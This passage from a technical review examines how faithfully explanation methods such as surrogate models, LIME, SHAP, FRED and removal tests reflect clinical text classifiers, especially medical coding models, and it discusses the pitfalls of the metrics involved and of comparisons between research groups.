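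AUC can also be high for a rare code that the stand-in predicts poorly. Suppose DR-CAML assigns a code to 5 of 3,373 test notes, and the stand-in ranks 60 other notes above all five. The AUC is still 0.98, but a threshold low enough to catch the five would also flag the 60, giving an F1 of 0.14. Macro F1 counts every code equally, so poor scores on thousands of rare codes lower it. Micro F1 pools all the decisions, which gives common codes more influence. Some of the low macro F1 may also be an artefact, because software usually scores a code as zero if the original model never assigns it in the test notes, so even a perfect copy would score below 1.

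The stand-ins therefore preserve much of DR-CAML's ranking but not its decisions at a fixed threshold. Choosing a separate threshold for each code might recover some of those decisions.

The 2021 preprint swaps the labels on the two correlations, giving 0.794 as the Pearson value. The 2022 version is probably right, because the paper also reports a Kendall rank correlation of 0.608, which would correspond to a Spearman correlation of about 0.80 if the data were normally distributed.

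Wood-Doughty and colleagues also built stand-ins for two other coding models. For HAN, a network that can't produce its own explanations, the stand-ins reached a micro F1 of 0.454, while the logistic regression reached 0.511 without being trained on HAN's predictions. A stand-in trained to imitate a model therefore won't necessarily match its decisions more closely than a classifier trained independently on the same task.

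### xRAC-KD: changing the loss

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans*, applied the same idea to RAC, a transformer-based coding model. Their version, xRAC-KD, fits the stand-ins to the logit of each probability p,

q = log(p / (1 − p)),

by minimising

‖q − s‖₂ + λ‖w‖₁,

where q now stands for RAC's logits across the codes, s for the stand-ins' outputs and w for the word weights. The second term, with λ = 0.001, favours short word lists. The reverse transformation turns every output into a probability between 0 and 1.

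The choice of transformation affects which errors get the most weight in the fit. On a plain logarithmic scale, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 are 0.59 apart, while 0.001 and 0.0001 are 2.30 apart. A fit on that scale therefore gives more weight to differences between negligible probabilities than to large errors near the decision threshold. On the logit scale, the distances are 2.20 and 2.30, so the two kinds of error get about the same weight.

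The next table compares each model with the true codes.

| Model | Micro F1 | Correct among the eight top-scored codes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.271 | 54.1% |
| Stand-ins for DR-CAML | 0.326 | 48.3% |
| DR-CAML | 0.536 | 70.1% |
| Stand-ins for RAC (xRAC-KD) | 0.460 | 61.6% |
| RAC | 0.586 | 75.4% |

DR-CAML's stand-ins did worse than logistic regression on the eight codes they scored highest. Wood-Doughty and colleagues suspected that fitting each code separately loses the codes' relative frequencies. Kim and colleagues used the same kind of linear model and beat logistic regression on both measures, which they attribute to using the logit. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, but they also had a stronger original model, RAC, to imitate, so the logit may not explain the whole gain. Their scores measure accuracy against the true codes, not agreement with RAC.

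### What coders thought of the evidence

The two groups reached very different conclusions about whether the stand-ins' snippets look convincing. Wood-Doughty and colleagues trained a classifier on one clinician's ratings from the 2018 study to predict which snippets that clinician would have found informative. They collected no new clinician ratings. The classifier labeled 52 of 99 snippets from the stand-ins as informative, compared with 48 of 99 from DR-CAML.

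This classifier was right 67% of the time overall and 61% of the time on notes it had not seen in training. Since the clinician had approved about 45% of the snippets, rejecting every snippet would have been right about 55% of the time. After allowing for the classifier's errors, the plausible ranges are 34 to 54 for the stand-ins and 34 to 53 for DR-CAML. The researchers call the methods "essentially indistinguishable".

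Kim and colleagues asked human annotators about 3,813 cases in which xRAC-KD and an attention-based version of RAC predicted the same code, showing them a snippet from each model.

| Share of snippets rated informative | Attention | Linear stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Six professional coders | 62.3% | 9.4% |
| Two annotators without coding training | 79.8% | 57.3% |

This is much stronger evidence about xRAC-KD than the classifier's score, and it is unfavourable. The choice of raters also matters a great deal, since the untrained annotators accepted six times as many of the stand-ins' snippets as the professionals did.

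The ratings cover the whole snippet, though, and the method selects only its four central words. In one example, the code was for dental caries and both snippets mentioned dental extractions. But the four highest-weighted words were "and right heart catheterization" for attention and "s p exploratory laparotomy" for the stand-in. The dental evidence was in the surrounding words, so a coder could have approved either snippet because of text the method had not selected.

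These ratings measure plausibility. A snippet that coders reject could still be an accurate account of what RAC used.

### Rudin's objection and the reply

Rudin argues that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because if it computed exactly what the original model computes, nobody would need the original. When an explanation looks odd, the user can't tell whether the surrogate or the original model is wrong, so has two models to troubleshoot. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

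Wood-Doughty and colleagues quote her objection and accept that no stand-in of this kind is perfect. They reply that measuring its agreement with the original model, both overall and on the prediction in question, lets users decide whether it is faithful enough for their purpose.

Checking each prediction is sound, but many would fail. If the stand-ins assign about as many codes as DR-CAML does, a micro F1 of 0.416 means they assign only about 42% of the codes that DR-CAML assigns. The user would have no usable explanation for the other 58%. More predictions would pass a looser check, such as whether both models rank the code highly for that note.

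Passing the check also doesn't show that the two models reach their predictions in the same way. In several of the paper's examples, DR-CAML's attention and its stand-in select almost the same text, but the paper also prints the three cases where they differ most.

| Code | Text with the highest attention in DR-CAML | Text chosen by the stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Major depression | "suicide attempt chronic migraine headaches depression" | "you were evaluated by psychiatry and will be transferred" |
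| Internal haemorrhoids | "underwent a colonoscopy with gi that also did not detect evidence" | "anxiety hemorrhoids past surgical history" |
| Kidney stones | "please call the office or go to" | "irritable bowel syndrome gastroparesis osteoporosis" |

The haemorrhoids case is the most worrying of the three because the stand-in's text looks like better evidence than DR-CAML's. If DR-CAML relied on the colonoscopy, the stand-in would supply a good reason for a prediction made on weak evidence, and a coder would have no cause to look further. But attention isn't a reliable record of what a network used either, so we can't tell from the table which text DR-CAML relied on.

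A stronger reply would also check whether the two models base their predictions on the same words. An analyst could delete every mention of "hemorrhoids" from the note and run both models again. If only the stand-in's score fell, DR-CAML didn't need that word for its prediction. Wood-Doughty and colleagues don't report such a test.

They also suggest that a sceptic could use the stand-ins in place of the original model. That would completely answer Rudin's objection, since the word weights would then be the actual calculation. However, the stand-ins are less accurate, with micro F1 falling from 0.536 to 0.326 for DR-CAML and from 0.586 to 0.460 for RAC. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, but her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, and discharge summaries are free text. Training by imitation is still worth considering for anyone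 who wants a linear coding model, because both sets of stand-ins had a higher micro F1 than logistic regression trained on the true codes.

### Findings from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies of medical coding mostly explain the neural network directly and compare the explanations with evidence marked by people. Beckh and colleagues used MDACE, a set of MIMIC-III records in which professional coders marked the text that justifies each code. They explained the predictions of different versions of PLM-ICD, a transformer-based coding model, using a method that multiplies attention by a gradient-based score. In about 80% of test cases, the explanations for the best version included at least one word or word piece that the coders had marked.

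That is a lenient standard, and exact matches were much rarer. In 212 of the 586 cases, the test used a code that the model had failed to predict, so a coder using the software would never see an explanation for it.

Some of the extra words were informative about the model, which picked out "ACE" (a type of blood-pressure drug) along with "hypertension" and used "anxiety" as evidence for depression. A drug may be a poor justification for a diagnosis code, but a faithful explanation should list it if the model uses it.

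Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, tested whether attention identifies text that the model needs. When they kept only the 200 words or word pieces with the highest attention (11% to 16% of the note), PLM-ICD's precision fell by 10% on the 50 most common codes and by 25% on the full set. Removing the selected text hurt PLM-ICD less than it hurt LAAT, another attention-based model. They think this is because PLM-ICD is good at finding evidence in the remaining text. A deletion test can therefore understate a word's importance if the note repeats its information elsewhere.

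They also had medical professionals mark evidence in 150 notes from MIMIC-IV. Attention matched their marks very poorly, with F1 scores between 3% and 9% for individual words and word pieces. The scores are low partly because the researchers selected so many of these for each code. The annotators marked only about 13 per code, so if the researchers selected 200, as their description suggests, even a perfect selection could not have scored above about 12%.

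Evidence written by the language model Gemini 2 Flash matched the professionals' evidence better, at 30% to 37%. But Gemini was given the code and asked to find support for it. Its answers can help a coder justify a bill, but they contain no information about why PLM-ICD chose the code.

A language model can also write down its evidence and then assign the codes itself. In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way on 248 annotated documents and 200,000 short evidence passages. Choosing from about 70,000 codes, it reached a micro F1 of 57.2% on MDACE, compared with 54.8% for PLM-ICD. They report that its evidence aligns closely with human annotations, which again supports plausibility. But the model can still read the rest of the note when it picks a code, so the passage it wrote down may not be the one that determined the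 code. The written evidence seems to affect what such a model learns. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model on about 120,000 full documents, adding evidence to the training examples raised its micro F1 on MDACE from 47.0% to 55.7%.

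## Measuring how much was lost

Because fidelity depends on which inputs the analyst compares, a check that someone else can repeat has to start by fixing them. It has five steps. The analyst

1. fixes the inputs in advance: the case to be explained, altered versions of it that played no part in the fit, and real cases that resemble it;
2. computes score fidelity and decision fidelity on each set;
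3. removes the highlighted units, then everything except the highlighted units, and records how the original model's output changes;
4. does the same for a trivial competitor, such as a surrogate that always gives one answer or a random choice of units;
5. repeats the whole check at several explanation sizes.

Fresh versions matter in step 1 because a flexible surrogate can memorise the sample it was fitted to. This is how XSPELLS reached a perfect fidelity score even though its explanations were poor.

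### Agreement in scores and in decisions

For a surrogate fitted to altered inputs, the usual measure of score fidelity is the weighted R-squared,

R² = 1 − Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² / Σ π(z)(f(z) − f̄)²,

where f is the original model's output, g is the surrogate's, π(z) is the weight for closeness and f̄ is the weighted average of f. An exact copy scores 1, a surrogate that always returns f̄ scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. R-squared can look bad when very little is wrong. If the model's output stays between 0.90 and 0.92 across the neighbourhood, a constant 0.91 is never off by more than 0.01, but its R-squared is at best 0.

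Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, use the average error instead:

score fidelity = 1 − (1/N) Σ |f(xᵢ) − gᵢ(xᵢ)|,

decision fidelity = (number of cases where f and gᵢ give the same label) / N.

Here gᵢ is the explanation's reconstruction for case i. The formulas evaluate it only at that case, so they don't measure how well the surrogate follows the model when the input changes. The scale also makes weak surrogates look better than they are. A surrogate that outputs 0.5 for every case always has a score fidelity of at least 0.5, because no probability is more than 0.5 away from 0.5.

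Decision fidelity has a worse problem when one class is rare. Suppose the original model flags 90 of 1,000 patients and the surrogate never flags anyone. They agree on 910 patients, so decision fidelity is 91%. The F1 score for each class exposes the failure:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The original model's labels count as the correct answers. TP is the number of patients both models put in the class, FP the number only the surrogate puts there, and FN the number only the original model puts there. F1 is 1,820/1,910, or 0.95, for "not flagged" and 0 for "flagged". Macro F1, the unweighted average of the class scores, is therefore about 0.48.

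A surrogate that flagged a random 9% of patients would agree with the model on about 84% of cases and have a macro F1 of about 0.50. So with two classes, an analyst should expect a macro F1 near 0.5 from a surrogate that has learned nothing.

Score fidelity has the same problem. If the model gives flagged patients 0.8 and everyone else 0.1, always predicting 0.1 has a score fidelity of 0.94, but an R-squared (with equal weights) of about −0.10. Precision can also make a rule look more informative than it is. For a patient this model doesn't flag, an empty rule that applies to everybody already has a precision of 0.91, so an anchor with a precision of 0.95 is only four percentage points better.

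### LIME and TreeSHAP on four healthcare datasets

Qureshi and colleagues published their comparison in PLOS ONE in July 2026. They used four public datasets with two outcomes each:

- Caesarean sections in national health surveys (26,284 rows);
- diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease (1,151 rows);
- breast cancer (569 rows);
- early signs of diabetes (520 rows).

The explanation tests used random forests because they had the best average F1 rank of the five kinds of model trained. Each forest had 100 trees and default settings. The table gives the fidelity of LIME and TreeSHAP to these forests on the test cases.

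| Dataset | LIME, scores | LIME, decisions | TreeSHAP, scores | TreeSHAP, decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean sections | 0.890 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.832 | 0.538 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Breast cancer | 0.883 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Early diabetes | 0.791 | 0.917 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

LIME's scores had the largest errors on early diabetes, but its decisions were by far the worst on diabetic retinopathy. The forest was only 68% accurate on retinopathy, so many of its probabilities were probably close to 0.5, where a small error can change the label.

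A decision fidelity of 0.538 is very poor, because always giving the forest's more common label would match the forest at least half the time. The study includes no such constant baseline, which would have made the figure easier to judge. The standard deviation of 0.499 reported beside it adds no information, since any quantity that is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.538 has a standard deviation of about 0.499, but Qureshi and colleagues read it as a sign of instability.

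TreeSHAP scores 1.000 because of local accuracy, the property that its weights and baseline sum to the prediction, as Qureshi and colleagues stress. Any list with this property would get the same score, even one that assigned the entire difference between the prediction and the baseline to the patient's age and zero to everything else. The score therefore can't distinguish a good division of credit from an absurd one, and it doesn't show the interactions combined in each weight.

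The explanation is also exact only when it includes the full list of feature weights. On the Caesarean data, an average of 3.9 features had a weight above a tenth of the largest one, and 18.1 had a weight above a hundredth of it. Showing only the top four would leave out about fourteen features from the second group.

Anchors is evaluated with different measures, precision and coverage. With a required precision of 0.95, its rules for breast cancer had about two conditions and covered 22% of cases. Its rules for retinopathy had about fourteen conditions, covered 1% of cases, and had an average precision of 0.94, slightly below the required 0.95. Both LIME and Anchors performed worst on the dataset where the forest was least accurate.

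### Removal tests

Fidelity compares the outputs of two models. A removal test goes back to the original model and checks whether the highlighted units matter to it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, set out the two measures behind the earlier comparison of FRED with other explainers:

sufficiency = f(x) − f(e),

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x \ e).

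Here f is the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text x, e is the highlighted words alone, and x \ e is the text without them. A good explanation has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. If f is 0.9 for a full note, 0.7 for its highlighted words alone and 0.3 for the rest of the note, then sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 and comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

An analyst needs both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The earlier model flags any note containing "sepsis" or "bacteraemia". If a note contains both words and the explanation highlights only "sepsis", sufficiency is 0, a perfect score, because "sepsis" alone is enough for the flag. Comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst value here, because the model still flags the note for "bacteraemia" after "sepsis" is removed. If the model instead required both words, highlighting only one would give 1 on both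 measures, which is perfect comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency.

Both values depend on how many words the explanation highlights, so DeYoung and colleagues average them over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random rankings, and a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.330, so it did find words that mattered to that classifier.

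They also tested a classifier that read reports of clinical trials and decided whether a treatment had raised, lowered or not affected an outcome. Doctors had marked the supporting evidence. Attention weights matched the doctors' marks far better than LIME did (0.506 against 0.014, which was also the score for random rankings). But removing the words with the highest attention barely changed the classifier's confidence (a comprehensiveness of −0.002), so this test gave no evidence that the classifier depended on them. LIME's comprehensiveness was also low, though, at 0.006, and the classifier performed poorly, with a macro F1 of 0.429 against the true answers, so there was little for any ranking to detect.

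#### The area under the deletion curve

The comparison of focused and ordinary LIME relied on the area under a deletion curve, which is smaller if the model's confidence falls faster as the analyst removes the top-ranked words. In their tests of FRED, Lopardo and colleagues define it as

area = (1/D) Σ [f(y⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) + f(y⁽ᵏ⁾)] / 2, summed from k = 2 to D,

where y⁽ᵏ⁾ is the text after k removals and D is the number of removals, at most 20. The printed formula has a flaw, because it adds up D − 1 terms and divides by D. Confidence that stayed at 1 throughout 20 removals would score 0.95, yet the paper contains scores as high as 0.995, so the software presumably divides by D − 1. With only two removals the two versions differ by a factor of two, so papers that report an area should say which one they used.

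An average can also be far from the values for almost all the individual texts. For restaurant reviews classified by RoBERTa, LIME's mean sufficiency was 0.527 with a standard deviation of 0.49, which is nearly the largest spread possible for values between 0 and 1. The highlighted words must have preserved nearly all of the classifier's confidence for about half of the reviews and almost none for the others. The share of texts that keep their predicted class would be a clearer summary. Showing the curve also helps, because a steep fall followed by a plateau, as in Miok and colleagues' discharge summaries, can have the same area under it as a steady decline.

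#### Scores from different models

Removal scores depend on the model as well as the explanation. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two linear models of four inputs, all equal to 1. One has the weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other has 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Removing the inputs one at a time in the correct order, from largest weight to smallest, lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second model, the average is 0.90. Both explanations rank the inputs correctly, but the second scores higher because its model relies on fewer inputs.

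Interactions between inputs also change the range of achievable scores. No explanation can score above 0.6 for comprehensiveness on a model that needs only one input from each of two pairs, but an explanation can reach 0.925 on a model that needs both inputs of each pair. On one set of real reviews, the highest achievable score averaged 0.3 for one neural classifier and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second.

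Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the limits for that model and text:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible).

The exact limits were computed only for texts of up to 12 words, because finding them means trying every order of removing the words. For longer texts, an approximate search keeps the best few orders at each step. Even when it keeps only five, a 132-word review still takes about 87,000 model queries, compared with LIME's default of 5,000. The rescaling changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations. An analyst comparing two explainers on the same note and model doesn't need to rescale, because both scores have the same limits.

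### Why the shortened input can mislead

Removal tests give the original model the same kind of unnatural fragments that LIME generates. When the model's confidence falls, the removed words may have been important, or the model may be responding to the unnatural input.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect on photographs. They replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact images fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network trained from scratch on the altered images reached 63.5%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the first network couldn't use it in that form.

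Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagree with part of this account. They say that for one fixed model, replacing the words must have caused the fall, since nothing else changed. Their concern is that the fall depends partly on chance, which is a problem for a user who wants to know what the model learned from its data. They imagine a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words, and an analyst who "removes" the word by replacing it with a mask token. Every importance score then depends on the classifier's output for the mask token. Because that token never appeared in the training data, the output comes largely from the random starting weights and the training settings.

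Experiments by Hase and colleagues support the worry. They compared LIME with random search, which draws explanations at random, scores each one on the removal test and keeps the best. Each method could run the model about 1,000 times. LIME had worse sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the classifier's confidence fell by an average of 20.0 percentage points with LIME's explanations and rose by 1.5 points with those from random search. Random search has an advantage because it optimises the quantity that the test measures, but the result also suggests that strange fragments can easily push a classifier to near-certainty. When the test was repeated on a classifier that had seen such fragments in training, confidence fell by 15.4 points with random search.

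### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is a better way of removing words. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in five ways and compared the classifiers' accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they used the classifier's own mask token or blocked its attention to the removed words. Replacing the words' vectors with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse. Averaging over words proposed by a language model was often more than 10 points worse, even though it should produce the most natural texts. They treat lost accuracy as a sign of unfamiliar input, which seems doubtful for that last method, because a language model that fills a gap with "good" where the author wrote "bad" lowers accuracy with an ordinary sentence.

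One group of researchers prefers to change how developers train the original model. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label and most of the words removed at random. On six datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on shortened texts by up to 22.9 points. It doubles the size of each training batch, and they don't claim that it removes the influence of chance completely. The larger obstacle in a hospital is that it requires a new model. If the hospital already uses a vendor's model, the explanations will describe the retrained model instead of the one in use.

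Hooker and colleagues' ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) test removes the features that an explainer ranks highest from every training and test case. It then trains new models on what remains, rather than retesting the original model, and measures how far accuracy falls. They tested 18 explanation methods at five levels of removal on three image datasets, training five networks for each combination, or 1,350 in all. Several widely used methods did no better than random rankings.

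Besides requiring a lot of computation, ROAR uses the accuracy of retrained models to evaluate an explanation of the original one. It can also miss important features that have substitutes. If a risk model uses urea and the retrained model can use creatinine instead, removing urea may not reduce accuracy. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing many levels of removal, so that a sudden drop in accuracy shows where the last substitute was removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and a related test, ROAD, have a persistent bias connected with the blurriness of heat maps, which has no obvious counterpart in a list of words.

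A compromise is to train one extra model on randomly masked inputs and use it to score every explainer, which avoids a separate round of training for each method. But Hase and colleagues object that the extra model may not rely on the same evidence as the model being explained.

### Label leakage

Label leakage, which may also affect UNRAVEL's importance scores, can raise an explanation's score on these tests. In an extreme case, an explainer could highlight the first word of every septic note and the last word of every other note. A model retrained on the highlights could learn this code and predict sepsis perfectly from words like "the", so ROAR-style retraining would give the explainer a high score.

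*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) describes a more ordinary form of leakage that affects LIME, SHAP and many other methods. These methods weight words by their support for one chosen class, so words that count against it rank at the bottom and an excerpt of the top words omits them. In the paper's example, a patient has a 55% chance of readmission and the discharge summary includes "denies chest pain". If the excerpt leaves out "denies", the chance appears to be 80%.

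If the explainer picks the class from the patient's true outcome, the excerpt can predict that outcome better than the whole note. Jethani and colleagues prove that this can happen, and that it can't happen on average for a method that never sees the outcome. Using the model's predicted class is therefore safer, but the excerpt can still make the prediction look more certain than it is. Also showing the strongest negative weights should reduce this problem, because "denies" could then appear.

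Their remedy is to value a set of words by how closely it reproduces the full range of probabilities:

value(s) = −KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | xₛ)),

where p(y | x) is the distribution over classes given the full input and p(y | xₛ) is the one given only the words in s. KL is the same measure of distance that FIT uses. For the readmission example, "chest pain" alone moves the probability from 55% to 80% and gets a value of −0.16, while "denies chest pain" keeps it at 55% and gets 0, the best possible value. A method that valued words by the probability of readmission would prefer "chest pain". SHAP-KL calculates Shapley values from this new measure, and FastSHAP-KL trains a network to produce them in one step.

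Jethani and colleagues tested these methods on three clinical tasks:

- detecting right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, from ECGs;
- grading diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the eye;
- predicting readmission within 30 days from MIMIC-IV discharge summaries.

For each method, they gave a growing share of the features it ranked highest to an extra model trained on randomly masked inputs. They recorded the log probability this model assigned to the true outcome and averaged it over all shares from 0% to 100%. Values closer to 0 are better.

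When the explainers had access to the true outcome, many of the older methods scored higher with part of the input than with all of it on all three tasks. Leakage or a weakness in the scoring model could explain this. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, which can't leak on average, exceeded the full-input score in only two cases, and only slightly, so leakage is probably the main cause.

The advantage was much less clear when the older methods used the predicted class, as they would in practice.

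| Method | ECG | Eye images | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| SHAP | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |

On ECGs, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL beat LIME and SHAP, although Grad-CAM, an older method for image networks, scored −0.069. On eye images, only FastSHAP-KL stood out. On discharge summaries, LIME and SHAP scored slightly better, but their confidence intervals overlapped with SHAP-KL's. A model that gave every patient a 50% chance of readmission would score −0.693, so all the methods were close to guessing on that task and the differences between them mean little.

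These scores also measure how well the selected features predict the patient's true outcome. An explainer for a bad risk model should sometimes select features that predict the outcome badly, and it would score lower for doing so.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by building a test case where they know what the explanation should contain. But they usually know only the rule used to assign the labels, not the rule the model learned, as was true of the synthetic sepsis notes used to test UNRAVEL.

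Hooker and colleagues' artificial dataset is a good example of how easily the two come apart. Each case has 16 measurements,

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10,

and the label is 1 if z is positive. Only the first four entries of a are non-zero, so only four measurements carry information about the label. The term dη is noise that affects all 16 together. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and then removed measurements in the worst possible order, with the twelve uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it didn't fall until the informative measurements began to go. They conclude that retraining gives the right verdict.

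But the original linear model probably did use the other twelve measurements. They share the noise η with the four informative ones, so a least-squares fit gives them non-zero weights to subtract that noise. Removing them leaves the noise in the model's output. Similarly, a patient's muscle mass may carry no information about kidney disease by itself but still help a model predict the disease from creatinine. A faithful explanation should describe what the model used, but the experiment's "known answer" describes where the information about the label lies.

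Using a model whose formula is known avoids that confusion. Lopardo and colleagues did this for FRED with linear classifiers and with models that return 1 only if certain planted words are all present. Even then, there may be no single correct explanation. For a rule that requires both "infection" and "hypotension", LIME gives the two words about equal weight, while FRED returns only the word that appears fewer times in the text, since removing that word is enough to change the output. Each answer is correct under its own method's definition, so a benchmark that accepts only one of them favors the method that produces it.

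Analysts can make such a test more realistic by planting a meaningless word in the training notes of one class, training a neural classifier, and confirming on new notes that adding or deleting the word changes its prediction. An explainer that doesn't list the word has missed something the model is known to use. Listing the word is weaker evidence that the explainer is reliable, because a single strong, isolated cue is about the easiest thing to find, while a real prediction may depend on dozens of weak cues that interact.

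## Comparing the research groups' results

A hospital can't tell from the published results which explanation method would lose the least information about its model, because each research group tested its own method and chose its own model, dataset and measure. The table shows one leading result per group, all on real text. The Antwerp row comes from *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, 2020), which introduced UNRAVEL.

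| Group | Original model | Data | Form of explanation | Measure | Explanation size | Leading figure | Who ran the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antwerp (Sushil and colleagues) | LSTM | Discharge notes, sepsis | Decision list | Macro F1 | 16 rules | 0.979 | Developers, against rules learned without gradients (0.617) |
| Vienna (Moradi and Samwald) | BioBERT | Passages on protein interactions | Itemsets of medical concepts | Label agreement | All itemsets that match the passage | 0.925 | Developers, against LIME (0.852) |
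| Johns Hopkins (Wood-Doughty and colleagues) | DR-CAML | Discharge summaries, 8,922 codes | One linear model per code | Macro AUC | About 50,000 weights per code, four words selected for display | 0.980 | Developers, against logistic regression (0.734) |
| Côte d'Azur (Lopardo and colleagues) | RoBERTa | Film reviews | Set of words (FRED) | Sufficiency, lower is better | 6.9% of the words | 0.201 | Developers, against LIME (0.348) |
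| XPROAX authors (Cai and colleagues) | Neural network or random forest | Restaurant reviews and product titles | Word weights, including absent words | Fall in confidence after suggested edits | One weight per word in the neighbouring texts | Up to 0.83 | Developers, against LIME (at most 0.56) |
| Ljubljana (Miok and colleagues) | ModernBERT | 20 discharge summaries | LIME weights | Area under the deletion curve, lower is better | Keyphrases and clinical entities only | 0.668 | Developers, against ordinary LIME (0.742) |

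In every row, the group that ran the comparison had developed the winning method. This could happen without bad faith, because developers know their own method best and may set up a competing one less well.

### Why the figures can't be ranked

The first two rows both compare predicted labels, but macro F1 and label agreement can rank two surrogates differently. Suppose the original model flags 50 of 1,000 notes. Surrogate A flags 10 of those 50 and nothing else. Surrogate B flags 45 of the 50, along with 45 notes that the original model doesn't flag. Surrogate A has the higher label agreement (96% versus 95%), but B has the higher macro F1 (0.81 versus 0.66).

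| Surrogate | Label agreement | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.960 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.950 | 0.81 |

A scores higher on label agreement and B scores clearly higher on macro F1, so the scores of 0.979 and 0.925 don't show that the Antwerp method is more accurate than the Vienna one.

Sufficiency depends on which words rank highest, not on the surrogate's predictions. Multiplying every LIME weight by ten would leave sufficiency unchanged but make the surrogate's predicted scores useless. The area under the deletion curve also depends only on the ranking.

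The stand-ins in the Johns Hopkins study had a macro AUC of 0.980 but a macro F1 of 0.052, so the choice of measure matters a great deal even within one study.

The difficulty of the data also differs between rows. Sushil and colleagues report that 70% of the septic patients' discharge notes mention sepsis directly, compared with 13% of the others. Their first rule predicts sepsis if the phrase "sepsis major surgical" (apparently a chief complaint followed by the next heading) strongly supports the prediction. It was right for all 209 training notes it covered. In the other notes, where fidelity was much lower, only 17% of septic cases mentioned sepsis.

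### Comparisons at equal size

Longer explanations have more room to match the original model, so a comparison is hard to interpret if one method's explanations are longer.

#### UNRAVEL and Anchors

On the film-review sentences of SST2, UNRAVEL reached a macro F1 of 0.802 with 87 rules, and Anchors reached 0.703 with 10. Counting rules understates the difference in length. Each Anchors rule tests for a single word, so the ten rules have ten conditions in total. UNRAVEL's first five rules alone have 20 conditions, and one of those rules requires that nine words or phrases be absent and that "dull" have a high positive score.

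Together, those five rules cover only 369 of the thousands of training sentences. With ten rules, UNRAVEL would probably leave most sentences to a default answer, and its lead over Anchors might disappear. Sushil and colleagues don't report UNRAVEL's score with ten conditions or Anchors' score with a much longer list, either of which would help test this.

The researchers also selected ten anchors to describe the whole classifier, although an anchor normally explains only one prediction. The list includes "if 'the' is present, negative" and "if 'a' is present, positive". These rules describe a sentiment classifier poorly, but they don't show how well an anchor explains the prediction it was built for.

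UNRAVEL's possible label leak also complicates the comparison. One rule predicts a negative review if "bad" followed by a full stop strongly supports the predicted class. The rule was right for all 36 sentences it covered, but "bad" will rarely give strong support to a positive prediction, so the condition itself may reveal the label.

Having more rules doesn't explain all of UNRAVEL's leads. On discharge notes, its 16 rules scored 0.979, while 825 rules learned without gradients scored 0.617. The possible leak could also have contributed to this result.

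#### FRED and LIME

On film reviews classified by RoBERTa, FRED scored better than LIME on sufficiency but highlighted more of the text, 6.9% of the words compared with 3.8%. In a 130-word review, FRED would highlight about nine words and LIME about five.

FRED-pos highlighted the same share of the text as LIME and had worse sufficiency (0.454 against 0.348). This suggests that the share highlighted accounts for some of FRED's advantage, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because FRED-pos also generates its altered texts differently. The sufficiency test replaces removed words with a placeholder, as standard FRED does when it builds its explanations. FRED-pos doesn't use that placeholder when it builds its explanations, which may put it at a disadvantage.

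Lopardo and colleagues also report experiments in which the methods highlighted equal or nearly equal shares of the text.

| Data and original model | Share highlighted | Measure | FRED | FRED-pos | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews, RoBERTa | About 12.7% | Sufficiency | 0.517 | 0.517 | 0.527 | 0.509 |
| | | Comprehensiveness | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.528 | 0.538 |
| Tweets, random forest | 10.8% | Sufficiency | 0.781 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
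| | | Comprehensiveness | 0.295 | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.281 |

At equal size, FRED beat LIME by 0.01 to 0.02 on restaurant reviews, with a standard deviation of about 0.49 between reviews. On tweets, standard FRED had clearly worse comprehensiveness than LIME, while FRED-pos matched LIME.

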